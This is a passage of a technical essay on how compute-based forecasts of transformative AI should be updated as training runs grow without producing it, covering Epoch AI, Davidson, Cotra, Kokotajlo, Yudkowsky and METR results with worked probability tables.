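Epoch AI makes a separate adjustment because the scaling-law method gives an upper bound on the compute needed. A model that writes papers no judge can tell from a scientist's can presumably do science, but a model might do science well long before it can imitate a scientist perfectly. A program can likewise be very good at Go without playing like a person. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* adds that AI might transform society by some route other than science. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that the distribution was too high because imitating people is an inefficient way to train powerful systems, and developers would switch to something better.

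To correct for this, Epoch AI shrinks the distance between each requirement and 1e25, measured in OOMs, to five sevenths of its original size:

$$\log_{10} R' = 25 + \tfrac{5}{7}\left(\log_{10} R - 25\right)$$

A requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and one of 1e39 becomes 1e35. Epoch AI doesn't derive the fraction. It says only that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if today's kind of language model remains the dominant approach, and reductions of two to four OOMs fit that. Requirements below 1e25 move up, so 1e18 becomes 1e20, which makes no sense as a correction to an upper bound. This matters little, because the update leaves hardly any probability below 1e25.

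The update on the absence of TAI shifts probability towards higher compute requirements, but the rescaling brings those requirements back down towards 1e25. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve in OOMs, with its median at 1e32 and a standard deviation of five. Multiplying by *L* and renormalising raises the median to about 8e32. Shrinking by 5/7 then lowers it to about 5e30, so the correction for the upper bound is more than twice as large as the update in OOMs.

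A forecaster who makes both adjustments should rescale first, because the absence of TAI is evidence about how much compute TAI needs, not about an upper bound on that amount. For example, rescaling turns a bound of 6.3e27 into an estimate of 1e27. If the forecaster updates first, the probability on that bound is multiplied by 80%, the value of *L* at 6.3e27, before renormalisation. It should instead be multiplied by 68%, the value of *L* at 1e27.

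The two adjustments also overlap. Under the Poisson process, TAI could already arrive with much less compute than *R*, for example because developers find a more efficient method than imitation. The rescaling counts this possibility again.

### Counting growth in compute instead of years

A slightly older model also learns from failure, but measures it differently. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He divides the history of AI research into trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If the chance on the first trial is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the expected chance on the next one is

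$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The parameter *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, determines how fast failures lower the estimate. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. If each calendar year is a trial, the first-trial chance is 1/300 and *v* is 1, then the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The update is small because someone who expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to be surprised by 64 years without it.

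Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Every OOM then contains about 231 trials. He starts with $1 of compute in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 OOMs and GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the record had grown by about 17.7 OOMs, which amounts to roughly 4,100 failed trials.

With *v* equal to 1, the formula leads to a simple approximation for the chance of AGI during the next *m* OOMs of growth:

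$$P \approx \frac{m}{M + n + m}$$

Here *n* is the number of OOMs that have already failed, and *M* is the number by which the forecaster originally gave AGI a 50% chance. Davidson considers two cases, one where the largest run of 2036 costs $100 million and one where it costs $100 billion. Assuming compute becomes 100 times cheaper, *m* is 3.3 in the first case and 6.3 in the second.

Suppose AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 1e24 FLOP, the computation of a human lifetime. That is about 18.2 OOMs above the starting point, so the chance by 2036 in the cheaper case is 3.3 / (18.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), or about 8%. Now suppose it had a 50% chance of arriving by 1e41 FLOP, the computation of evolution, and that nothing below 1e21 could have worked. The chance by 2036 rises to 3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, even though this assumption looks much more pessimistic. It rises because only 2.5 OOMs of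 failure now count against AGI, instead of 17.7.

Davidson's own results for AGI by 2036 are:

| Basis for the compute trials | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution, counting from 1e21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Equal probability per OOM from 1e21 to 1e41 | 15% | 29% |
| Derived from the calendar-year estimate | 7% | 13% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

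Davidson gives both cases equal weight, which makes the central compute-based estimate 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%. The third row also uses truncation, but in a different form. He spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 20 OOMs, removes the 2.7 OOMs that developers had already covered, and renormalises.

The cheaper case projected compute growth that has turned out to be far too slow. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5e26 FLOP, but Grok 4 had already used 5e26 FLOP by 2025. Under the lifetime assumption, going those extra 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) without AGI lowers the chance of AGI per further OOM only from about 2.8% to 2.6%.

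If compute had stayed at its 2020 level instead, Davidson's compute trials would have stopped, and further years without AGI would not have changed the estimate. Epoch AI's model would have counted each of those years as evidence. Counting them makes sense if researchers have enough compute and are still looking for the right method, but not if they simply need larger runs.

Davidson handles this uncertainty by giving weight to both calendar-year and compute trials, then updating the weights according to how probable AGI by 2020 had been under each version. When he gave equal weights to the calendar-year version and an aggressive compute version, the compute version's weight fell from 50% to 23%. When he paired the calendar-year version with the evolution version, in which the count of failures had hardly begun, the evolution version's weight rose to 55%.

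A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the framework, arguing that no event in the history of AI was clearly a "first trial" and that nobody could give one a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer is that trials are only a convenient way to describe a distribution over the total effort AGI will take. Dividing that effort into smaller trials makes no difference if the forecaster chooses *N* to match an overall judgment, such as a 25% chance of success in the first century. The forecaster then doesn't need to identify a first trial, but still needs a basis for the judgment about the first century. Davidson bases his on loose comparisons with other ambitious research goals, all of which he considers fairly weak evidence.

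## How the update changes the distribution

The absence of TAI so far makes low compute requirements less likely, which raises the median estimate of the compute needed. Available compute has also grown, so TAI may look nearer or further away than before, depending on how the forecaster spread probability over amounts of compute nobody has tried. This is easiest to see when the update rules out all requirements below a cutoff, but an update that reduces their probability gradually follows the same pattern.

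### The median after a cut

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the original distribution at or below 10^*x* FLOP, and let *c* be the cut. Truncation removes *F*(*c*) and divides the rest by 1 − *F*(*c*), so above the cut the share at or below *x* becomes

$$F_c(x) = \frac{F(x)-F(c)}{1-F(c)}$$

Setting this to one half gives the new median *m*:

$$F(m) = F(c) + \frac{1-F(c)}{2}$$

Setting *x* to *c* + *k* gives the chance that the next *k* OOMs are enough:

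$$\frac{F(c+k)-F(c)}{1-F(c)}$$

For example, a normal distribution over log10 FLOP with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 4 has 30.9% of its probability below 10^29 FLOP. Removing that part leaves 69.1%. Half of the remainder, 34.6%, lies above the new median, so the new median is where the original distribution's cumulative probability reaches 65.4%. That is 0.4 standard deviations above the original mean, or about 10^32.6 FLOP.

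| Cut (FLOP) | Share removed | New median (log10 FLOP) | Distance left (OOMs) | Chance that the next two OOMs are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 2% | 31.1 | 8.1 | 5% |
| 1e25 | 7% | 31.3 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 1e27 | 16% | 31.8 | 4.8 | 18% |
| 1e29 | 31% | 32.6 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 1e31 | 50% | 33.7 | 2.7 | 38% |
| 1e33 | 69% | 35.1 | 2.1 | 49% |

The median rises with each row of the table, but more slowly than the cut, so the distance between them keeps shrinking. A forecaster who updates a bell curve and finds that this distance has grown has made an arithmetic mistake.

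The near-term chance is also easy to get wrong. With 1e29 already available, the chance of TAI by 1e31 is 28%. The 50% given by *F*(31) on the original curve is too high because it still includes the 31% probability assigned to compute levels already reached without TAI. Subtracting the 31% without renormalising gives 19%, which is too low because the remaining probability sums to only 69%.

When the cut *c* rises slightly, the updated median *m* rises by *f*(*c*) / (2*f*(*m*)) times as much, where *f* is the original probability density per OOM. The distance between the cut and the median therefore shrinks whenever the density at the median is more than half the density at the cut. For this bell curve, the median rises by 0.16 OOMs per OOM increase in the cut when the cut is at 1e25, and by 0.48 when it is at 1e29.

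### How the upper tail matters

Distributions other than the bell curve can behave quite differently. In the next table, the three alternatives all start at 1e25 and have their median at 1e31. Each cell gives the distance to the median, then the chance that the next two OOMs are enough.

| Shape | Cut at 1e25 | Cut at 1e29 | Cut at 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 6.3 OOMs, 10% | 3.6 OOMs, 28% | 2.7 OOMs, 38% |
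| Log-uniform (equal probability per OOM), up to 1e37 | 6 OOMs, 17% | 4 OOMs, 25% | 3 OOMs, 33% |
| Exponential in OOMs | 6 OOMs, 21% | 6 OOMs, 21% | 6 OOMs, 21% |
| Heavier tail | 6 OOMs, 25% | 10 OOMs, 17% | 12 OOMs, 14% |

The log-uniform distribution has an upper limit, so every OOM that proves insufficient uses up part of a fixed range. In the exponential distribution, each OOM has the same chance of being enough, about 11%, if all the earlier ones have failed, so the median is always six OOMs beyond the compute developers have already tried.

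The heavier tail comes from Davidson's rule for counting growth in compute, with one virtual success and a 50% chance of success within the first six OOMs. Under that rule, the median distance to success is six OOMs plus the number already tried without success. Here, failure is mostly evidence that the problem is harder than the forecaster thought.

The same evidence makes TAI look nearer in compute to someone who is confident of an upper limit and further away to someone who isn't. Forecasters seldom have strong reasons for the shape of the far tail. A bell curve is convenient, but using one implies great confidence about that tail. After a cut at 1e37, which removes 93% of the example curve, what remains implies a 66% chance that the requirement lies within the next two OOMs.

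This changes considerably if the forecaster reserves some probability for the possibility that the whole curve is wrong. For example, the forecaster might reserve 10%, as Cotra did, and place it far above every amount in the table.

| Cut (FLOP) | Next two OOMs, bell curve alone | Next two OOMs, with the 10% reserve | Reserve's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e29 | 28% | 24% | 14% |
| 1e31 | 38% | 31% | 18% |
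| 1e33 | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| 1e35 | 58% | 34% | 41% |
| 1e37 | 66% | 25% | 62% |

The reserve makes little difference at 1e29. The near-term chance starts to fall at about 1e33 and is still falling at 1e37, where the reserve makes up most of the remaining probability.

When a distribution has two humps, an update can bring the median closer while lowering the chance that the next few OOMs of compute are enough for TAI. Cotra told Filan that people's views on timelines were artificially bimodal. One group thought a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap and expected human-level AI any day, while another thought deep learning couldn't get there and guessed something like 70 years. A simple imitation of this puts half the probability on a bell curve centred on 1e28 and half on one centred on 1e38, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. When the cut moves from 1e28 to 1e31,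 the distance to the median falls from 9 OOMs to 7, but the chance that the next two OOMs are enough drops from 27% to 2%. Forecasters should therefore report both numbers.

### A peak just above the threshold

If the forecaster cuts the original bell curve at 1e31, the next OOM is the most likely, with a 20% chance, and the three after it have 19%, 16% and 14%. If the cut is at 1e33, the peak is just above 1e33 and the next OOM has a 27% chance. On a plot, this looks like a prediction that TAI is about to arrive.

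No observation favours the amounts just above the threshold, though. After the cut, 3e31 and 3e35 have the same odds relative to each other as before. The density is highest at the threshold only because the curve was already falling there. If the forecaster cuts at 1e29 instead, the peak stays at 1e31, and a log-uniform distribution has no peak wherever the forecaster cuts it.

If moving the threshold by an OOM also moves the peak, the cut produced the peak. A taper mostly avoids this problem. A taper that rises in a straight line from 1e29 to 1e33 removes half of the curve, as the cut at 1e31 does, but leaves 12% in the OOM above 1e31 instead of 20%.

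The 38% chance for the two OOMs after 1e31 follows from the original curve, and someone who trusts that curve should accept it. But it depends on a guess about the upper tail, and developers might still be very far from TAI.

The first brain-based forecasts show how misleading repeated truncation could have been. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers did reach that speed by then, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Someone could have drawn a bell curve around Moravec's figure with a standard deviation of one OOM, and then only truncated it as computers got faster. By the early 2020s a Japanese supercomputer could perform 1e17 operations per second, four standard deviations above the mean. Truncating the curve there would have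 put its median only 0.16 OOMs higher, at a machine about 45% faster, so the forecaster would have spent years expecting AI to arrive imminently.

Under the original curve, the probability that a machine this fast would not be enough for transformative AI was about 3 in 100,000. After a surprise that large, the forecaster should replace the curve instead of cutting it again.

### Forecasts that keep receding

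Later forecasters replaced it. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation in all the brains that preceded modern humans and got about 1e43 operations. Cotra's report instead estimated the compute needed to train a model. Yudkowsky (2021) thinks both estimates repeat Moravec's mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which he argues with forecasters from several decades, including an imaginary Open Philanthropy.

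Yudkowsky cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median of about 2050 fits the rule. He expects that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

Platt's rule is only roughly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that Moravec's date was 22 years away when he gave it, as was the date of 2023 that Ray Kurzweil gave in 2001. Vernor Vinge gave the thirty years that the rule predicts in 1993, but he knew of the rule and may have been joking. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past predictions, and it matched the rule poorly. When he excluded predictions later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit was tolerable and the median forecast was 25 years away.

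Updating on the fact that AI hasn't arrived doesn't explain why forecasts would always stay thirty years away. With a bell curve or a log-uniform distribution, the expected distance between available and required compute shrinks as compute grows. It stays constant only with an exponential distribution. Someone who kept truncating a narrow curve around Moravec's figure would have expected AI within months. If forecasts do stay thirty years away, the forecasters must be changing their models or choosing a date that sounds reasonable.

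A series of postponed forecasts is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If TAI had arrived before one of the medians, nobody would still be forecasting it, so we only see the histories in which it didn't. Even a well-calibrated forecaster has a 50% chance of passing their first median without TAI, and a 25% chance of passing both that median and the one they set after updating.

Cotra's interview with Filan describes one way forecasts could really keep moving further into the future. Filan asked whether someone building her model in 2050 would include the algorithmic progress she was predicting. She agreed that the method is "kind of timeless", because people could have made the basic argument about the brain's computing power at any time since about 1950. Anyone who repeats the argument each decade with the same central estimate of the compute needed ignores the algorithmic progress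 made in between.

At the rates in Cotra's model, the compute budget gains 3.9 orders of magnitude on the requirement in a decade, about 1.2 of them from better algorithms. Ignoring that algorithmic progress would delay the forecast by about three years per decade, or nearly five at the faster rates measured since 2020. For Platt's rule to hold, the delay would have to be ten years per decade. Cotra tried to limit the problem by making her estimate of the AI model's size relative to the brain wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly change it.

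Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy that the method doesn't automatically lead to an estimate of 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had used the same analysis to reach 15 or less. He also didn't mind the comparison with Moravec. He argued that if TAI arrives around 2060, as he then expected, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology that nobody knew how to build, and much better than the common view that it was too remote to think about.

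Yudkowsky's deeper objection doesn't depend on the record of dates. He thinks the arrival of AGI depends on the available hardware, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available hardware. He also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Karnofsky answered that he would be interested in power consumption too if, as with compute, AI had improved steadily as it rose and it was only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

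In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how Yudkowsky can be sure that Cotra's date is too late if a brain-sized network might not work at all, since the requirement could then be higher than she thinks. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates two claims. He thinks the biological estimate gives very little information about timing, and he believes, from his own model, that AGI will come sooner. The doubt about the method is a reason for a larger reserve or a heavier upper tail, and his own model would add probability at the low end, but neither is a reason to keep the original curve and truncate it.

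Yudkowsky also suspected, wrongly, that a network like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that level, however large developers made it. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind he seemed to expect has appeared. But he was right about the direction. Most expectations now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the forecast he was criticising moved to an earlier date.

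In 2020 terms, the largest training run has grown by six orders of magnitude, from about 10^23 FLOP to about 10^29, without producing transformative AI. In the example bell curve, updating on that failure raises the median requirement by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, from 10^31.1 to 10^32.6 FLOP. The gap between the largest run and the median therefore shrinks from 8.1 orders of magnitude to 3.6.

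### Whether twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough

A forecaster can also revise the distribution from its upper end. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects that used 1e23 FLOP by 2020 could have used 1e35. He asks how likely TAI would then have been by the end of 2020. That probability is the share of the requirement distribution below 1e35 FLOP, an amount he takes to be roughly Cotra's median.

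He describes five things people could have built. One is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar that plays all 30,000 games in an online store and also learns to predict text and video. Another is a language model with 1e17 parameters, arranged in large "bureaucracies" of copies that divide up tasks and check each other's work. The others are a simulation of evolution, a search through engineering designs, and a search through simulated brains. He thought each would probably lead to something transformative within five years and put the overall probability at 90%. He would have put it at 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's views and unknown problems.

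Suppose someone who agrees with Cotra's 50% probability for amounts below 1e35 is persuaded to raise it to 80%. The simplest method is to multiply the probabilities below 1e35 by 1.6 and those above it by 0.4. The old 30% point then becomes the 48% point, and Kokotajlo calculates that the median date moves from just after 2050 to just after 2040. But this method makes the density drop fourfold at exactly 1e35, which Kokotajlo calls "obviously silly". A smooth taper would have to start well before 1e35, which would put more of the probability at lower amounts and make the median date even earlier.

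The researcher Rohin Shah objected to the simulated brains because he hadn't heard of anyone producing a simulated worm this way, though it should cost very little. A worm has 302 neurons. At Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2e6 FLOP per second for each neuron, simulating 100 worm brains for a day in each of 100 generations of selection would take about 3e17 FLOP and cost around $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably much harder to simulate per neuron than people, but even if they were 100 times harder, the cost would be only $300. The objection hardly affects his total, because he already considered this the least promising of the five projects.

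Other readers questioned whether an argument about 12 OOMs says anything about 6. If someone shows that a trillion dollars would pay for a project, one asked, why should that make anyone think a million would? Kokotajlo answered that ruling out the highest requirements means renormalising, which raises all the others in proportion. Another reader showed with two coins why that can fail:

| Outcome | Score | Before | After seeing that the second coin is heads | Renormalising without thinking |
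|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| First tails, second heads | 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Both tails | 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Seeing the second coin rules out a score of 3, but it also rules out half of the ways to score 1. Similarly, whether 6 OOMs are enough might depend on a lucky discovery unrelated to whether brain-sized networks work. Learning that such networks would work with 12 OOMs then adds probability mainly between 6 and 12. Kokotajlo accepted the logic but thought that existing methods might succeed anywhere from the first extra OOM onwards, so his argument should raise the probability of the lower amounts too. Under Bayes' rule, simple renormalisation is correct only if the new evidence is equally likely under every remaining requirement.

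Kokotajlo also argued for more probability on the lower amounts because probability should be spread smoothly. Someone who gives 80% to the first 12 OOMs but only 20% to the first 6 has 60% on OOMs 7 to 12, or 10% per OOM. The remaining 20% would average less than 2% per OOM if it were spread over another 12 or more. He thought nobody could know enough to justify such a steep drop, and that someone with 80% by 12 OOMs should have at least 40% by 6.

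One reader defended the drop by arguing that if a trillion times more compute weren't enough, something basic must be missing, and a thirteenth OOM would be unlikely to supply it. This is a fair reason for low probability above 12 OOMs, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop at 12, because the arguments that 12 OOMs are enough apply almost as well to 11 or 10. Another reader avoided the problem by giving 65% to the first 12 OOMs, including 25% to the first 6, which averages about 4% per OOM over the first 6 and 7% over the next 6.

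Developers have now covered roughly the first six of these OOMs in effective compute. For simplicity, the next table truncates each view's distribution at that point instead of tapering it.

| View | First 6 OOMs | First 12 OOMs | Chance that OOMs 7 to 12 are enough, after the first 6 have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and smooth | 25% | 65% | 53% |
| Kokotajlo's minimum | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Concentrated between 6 and 12 | 20% | 80% | 75% |

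The concentrated view gave the lowest chance of early success before the update, but it now gives the highest chance of success within the next six orders of magnitude of compute. This is because the update removed only a fifth of its probability, and most of the rest lies just above the cutoff.

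## Using what today's systems can do to reweigh the high end

Training runs so far have not produced TAI, but the abilities of the systems they did produce are evidence about how much more compute is needed. If TAI were fifteen OOMs away, a forecaster would probably have expected the systems of 2020 to be less capable than they were. Their capability therefore counts against the highest compute requirements, although the absence of TAI makes those requirements more likely.

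### Kokotajlo's complaint

Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in 2020 in a comment on Cotra's draft. He thought it unfair to use recent evidence to lower the probability of low compute requirements without also lowering the probability of some high ones. He conceded that the boom in deep learning was a little smaller than he would expect if one more OOM were enough for TAI, but it was much larger than he would expect if fifteen more were needed. Fifteen OOMs above AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP is 1e38, the median of Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis, and roughly a quarter of her distribution lay above that.

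He also noted that GPT-3, the most impressive model he knew of, had only a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. He wanted to put at least a couple more percentage points of probability on transformative AI needing only a few more orders of magnitude of compute, in case the scaling laws that implied otherwise were wrong or didn't apply.

Cotra replied that the two reductions work differently. The absence of TAI is evidence against only some of the compute amounts within a hypothesis, so she lowered the probability of those amounts within each one. She saw no specific reason to cut a few orders of magnitude from the high end, so she accounted for the evidence against high requirements in how she weighted the hypotheses. She had given the evolution and long-horizon hypotheses less weight than the short- and medium-horizon ones because they fit the evidence as a whole less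 well. Someone who expected a scaled-up GPT to be transformative could put more weight on the short-horizon hypothesis and shorten its feedback times.

This answers the charge that she had ignored the high end. Lowering a hypothesis's weight is a correct Bayesian update if the evidence is equally likely under every amount of compute the hypothesis covers. It is hard to see why GPT-3's abilities would be more likely if TAI needed 1e39 FLOP than if it needed 1e42.

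It doesn't show that Cotra had lowered the high end enough. Readers can check the endpoints of her taper against prices, but her weights combine the abilities of current systems with everything else she believed, so nobody can tell how much those abilities affected them. The weights also go out of date in a way the taper doesn't. Suppose a forecaster repeats the low-end update with today's compute and removes 80% of the weight on the lifetime hypothesis, 30% of the weight on the short-horizon hypothesis and nothing else. Renormalising then raises the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 11.1%, even though AI improved faster over those six years than Cotra had expected. Kokotajlo's complaint is therefore stronger against someone who reuses her 2020 weights than it was against her.

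### Absence and ability in one update

A forecaster can treat both observations as a single piece of evidence: TAI doesn't exist, but systems with today's abilities do. The likelihood of that evidence for a requirement *r* is

$$P(\text{no TAI} \mid r) \times P(\text{today's abilities} \mid r, \text{no TAI})$$

The left-hand factor is *L*, as before. The table uses invented numbers for both.

| Further compute needed | Before | *L* | Likelihood of today's abilities | After non-arrival alone | After both |
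|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7% | 7% |
| Up to 5 OOMs | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 35% | 56% |
| 5 to 10 OOMs | 25% | 1 | 0.3 | 29% | 28% |
| More than 10 OOMs | 25% | 1 | 0.1 | 29% | 9% |

Non-arrival alone raises the bottom row's probability from 25% to 29%. Adding the evidence from today's abilities lowers it to 9%, so the combined update lowers the probabilities at both ends. Today's abilities have a likelihood of only 0.3 under the top row because, if developers already had enough compute, we would expect systems even closer to TAI. A forecaster who has already lowered *L* because TAI had no profitable forerunners should not also lower the 0.3 for that reason.

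Kokotajlo's doubts about armchair speculation apply at the high end too. We can include them by assuming a 50% chance that today's abilities are no evidence about the distance to TAI, in which case the likelihood of those abilities is 0.3 in every row. Averaging the likelihoods under the two possibilities gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bottom row's probability still falls, from 25% to 19%.

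Putting less probability on the high end has a limited effect on near-term forecasts, because the probability removed is spread across all the remaining hypotheses. Dropping the evolution hypothesis entirely would multiply every other probability by 1/0.9, so a 20% chance of TAI within some period would become 22%. Also dropping the long-horizon hypothesis and Cotra's 10% reserve would raise it to 31%.

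### Seconds of evolution and the brains of bees

Cotra's evolution hypothesis assumes that evolution used 1e25 FLOP per second, so AlphaStar's whole training run was equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, which used about 2.1e25 FLOP, or two seconds of evolution. They write that, taken literally, this would lead them to expect GPT-4 to manage only about as much as the world's nematode worms do in a second. They find it hard to take the largest estimates seriously when AI has come so far with so little compute.

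The comparison is good evidence that training a network gets more out of each FLOP than natural selection did, but weaker evidence about the total compute needed for TAI. GPT-4 learned from human-written text, so it benefited from computation that human brains had already done, and this may not help with skills that nobody has written down. The last abilities needed for TAI could also take far more compute than the early ones.

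Ahuja and Schmidt also collect attempts to correct the 1e41 estimate. Simulating an environment for the evolving animals might add as much as 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible. An estimate based on the energy the Earth receives from the sun gave 1e45, and their own version of that method gave an upper bound of about 2e40. Another correction, of up to six OOMs, comes from a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our own history may have been unusually lucky. These totals are all so far out of reach that choosing between them affects a forecast for the next few decades much less than the weight given to the hypothesis does.

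Cotra also compared AI systems with individual animals, claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using similar amounts of compute. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (guicost, 2021) tested this claim using an experiment in which bees saw a picture in a maze and then had to choose a picture of the same kind, such as a landscape or a plant stem, from four others. The bees were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Vision models did about as well on a similar task with roughly a thousandth of the compute. Putting that ratio into Cotra's model moves the median date from 2050 to 2035, although guicost advised moving it only to about 2045 because the result was so uncertain.

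The comparison probably overstates the models' abilities relative to bees'. Bees use their eyesight for many other things, such as judging distance and detecting movement, and they need far fewer examples to learn from. A bee may also recognise the right picture and still fly somewhere else. For reasons like these, Rohin Shah guessed that a transformative model would need about 20 times less compute to run than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less.

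Even Shah's figure would greatly reduce the compute requirement. Cotra's central estimate was a model ten times larger than the brain, so his is 200 times smaller than hers. If the number of parameters shrinks in proportion, the model also needs fewer training examples. With an α of 0.8 in her formula, training compute falls by a factor of 200^1.8, or about 14,000, and the long-horizon median drops from 1e38 to about 7e33 FLOP. Evidence about abilities can therefore shift the distribution within a high-end hypothesis. Cotra's reply to Kokotajlo left this out, and a forecaster who changed only the weights on the hypotheses would leave the long-horizon median at 1e38.

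### How Hobbhahn and Cotra changed the weights

About two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published his own version of her model, with a best guess and a more aggressive alternative.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short-horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
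| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long-horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

Hobbhahn cut the probability of the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, as Ahuja and Schmidt report. That cut implies that the evidence is about 3.6 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. But in his best guess he slightly raised the probability of the long-horizon hypothesis, so the combined probability of the two hypotheses that require the most compute fell only from 25% to 20%. That drop can't account for much of the 16-year change in his median. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that a transformative model needs about a third as much computation as the brain rather than ten times as much.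 In December 2023 he moved his median again, to 2030 or earlier.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She pointed out that the increase in probability amounts to treating everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as three times more likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

She also gave significant weight to a new hypothesis that training a language model of roughly the brain's size would be enough. Such a model gets feedback about once per subjective second, compared with an average of about once every 32 seconds in her short-horizon hypothesis, so the compute requirement is about 1.5 OOMs lower. In 2020 she had told Kokotajlo to express this view by adjusting the short-horizon hypothesis, but she now treated it as a separate hypothesis.

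Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI, which had little to do with what AI systems could already do. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the development of AI that could automate the rest of science. This also made short feedback times more plausible, since an AI developer can learn from huge amounts of existing code. And she no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

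Evidence from the systems themselves came further down her list. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't, which modestly raised her confidence in it. Progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much that should count. Her method had never been much help in predicting near-term abilities. To predict them, she would have needed to know how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. On the other hand, companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected.

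### Day-long tasks in 2026

In 2021 Cotra told Filan that she would change her weights most if a model used less compute than her formula implied to learn a task that seemed to need a long wait for feedback. Her example was a puzzle game that takes a good player an hour and gives no score until it is solved. If a model could learn it with much less compute than hour-long feedback should require, she would put a lot more weight on requirements like those of the short-horizon hypothesis.

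Something similar has since happened with software. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the best models' time horizons as being in the range of hours and about to reach a day. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

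METR's time horizon measures how long a task is, while Cotra's horizon length measures how long a model waits for feedback during training. In Cotra's formula, training a model of her central size with feedback once a day takes about 2.7e34 FLOP, or 2,700 times the short-horizon median. The largest training runs so far used the equivalent of 1e29 to 4e29 FLOP in the same 2020 terms. So models now do day-long tasks with about five orders of magnitude less compute than day-long feedback would require. Part of the difference may be that these models are smaller than the one she had in mind and the tasks are narrower. But if models can learn day-long tasks without day-long feedback, year-long projects may not need year-long feedback either, which makes the long-horizon hypothesis less likely.

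Astral Codex Ten gives another argument against horizons of years. If the average employee at an AI company stays for less than a year, then a series of people who each stay for less than a year can evidently do valuable work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that a horizon of a few weeks to a few months would be enough for AI to start seriously improving itself.

The same article concludes that METR's results also rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, since models can already do tasks that take seconds. This doesn't follow from Cotra's definition, because a model trained on feedback every few seconds may do tasks that last for hours. Her short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP is also still at least 1.4 OOMs above the largest training run.

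AI systems also proved major theorems in 2026 that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If TAI needs 1e41 FLOP, developers had less than a hundred-billionth of that compute when their systems proved these theorems. A forecaster might say that such abilities had a 5% chance of appearing by now under the evolution hypothesis and a 30% chance under the medium-horizon hypothesis. Starting from Cotra's weights, the odds of the evolution hypothesis against the medium-horizon hypothesis would then fall from 1:3 to 1:18.

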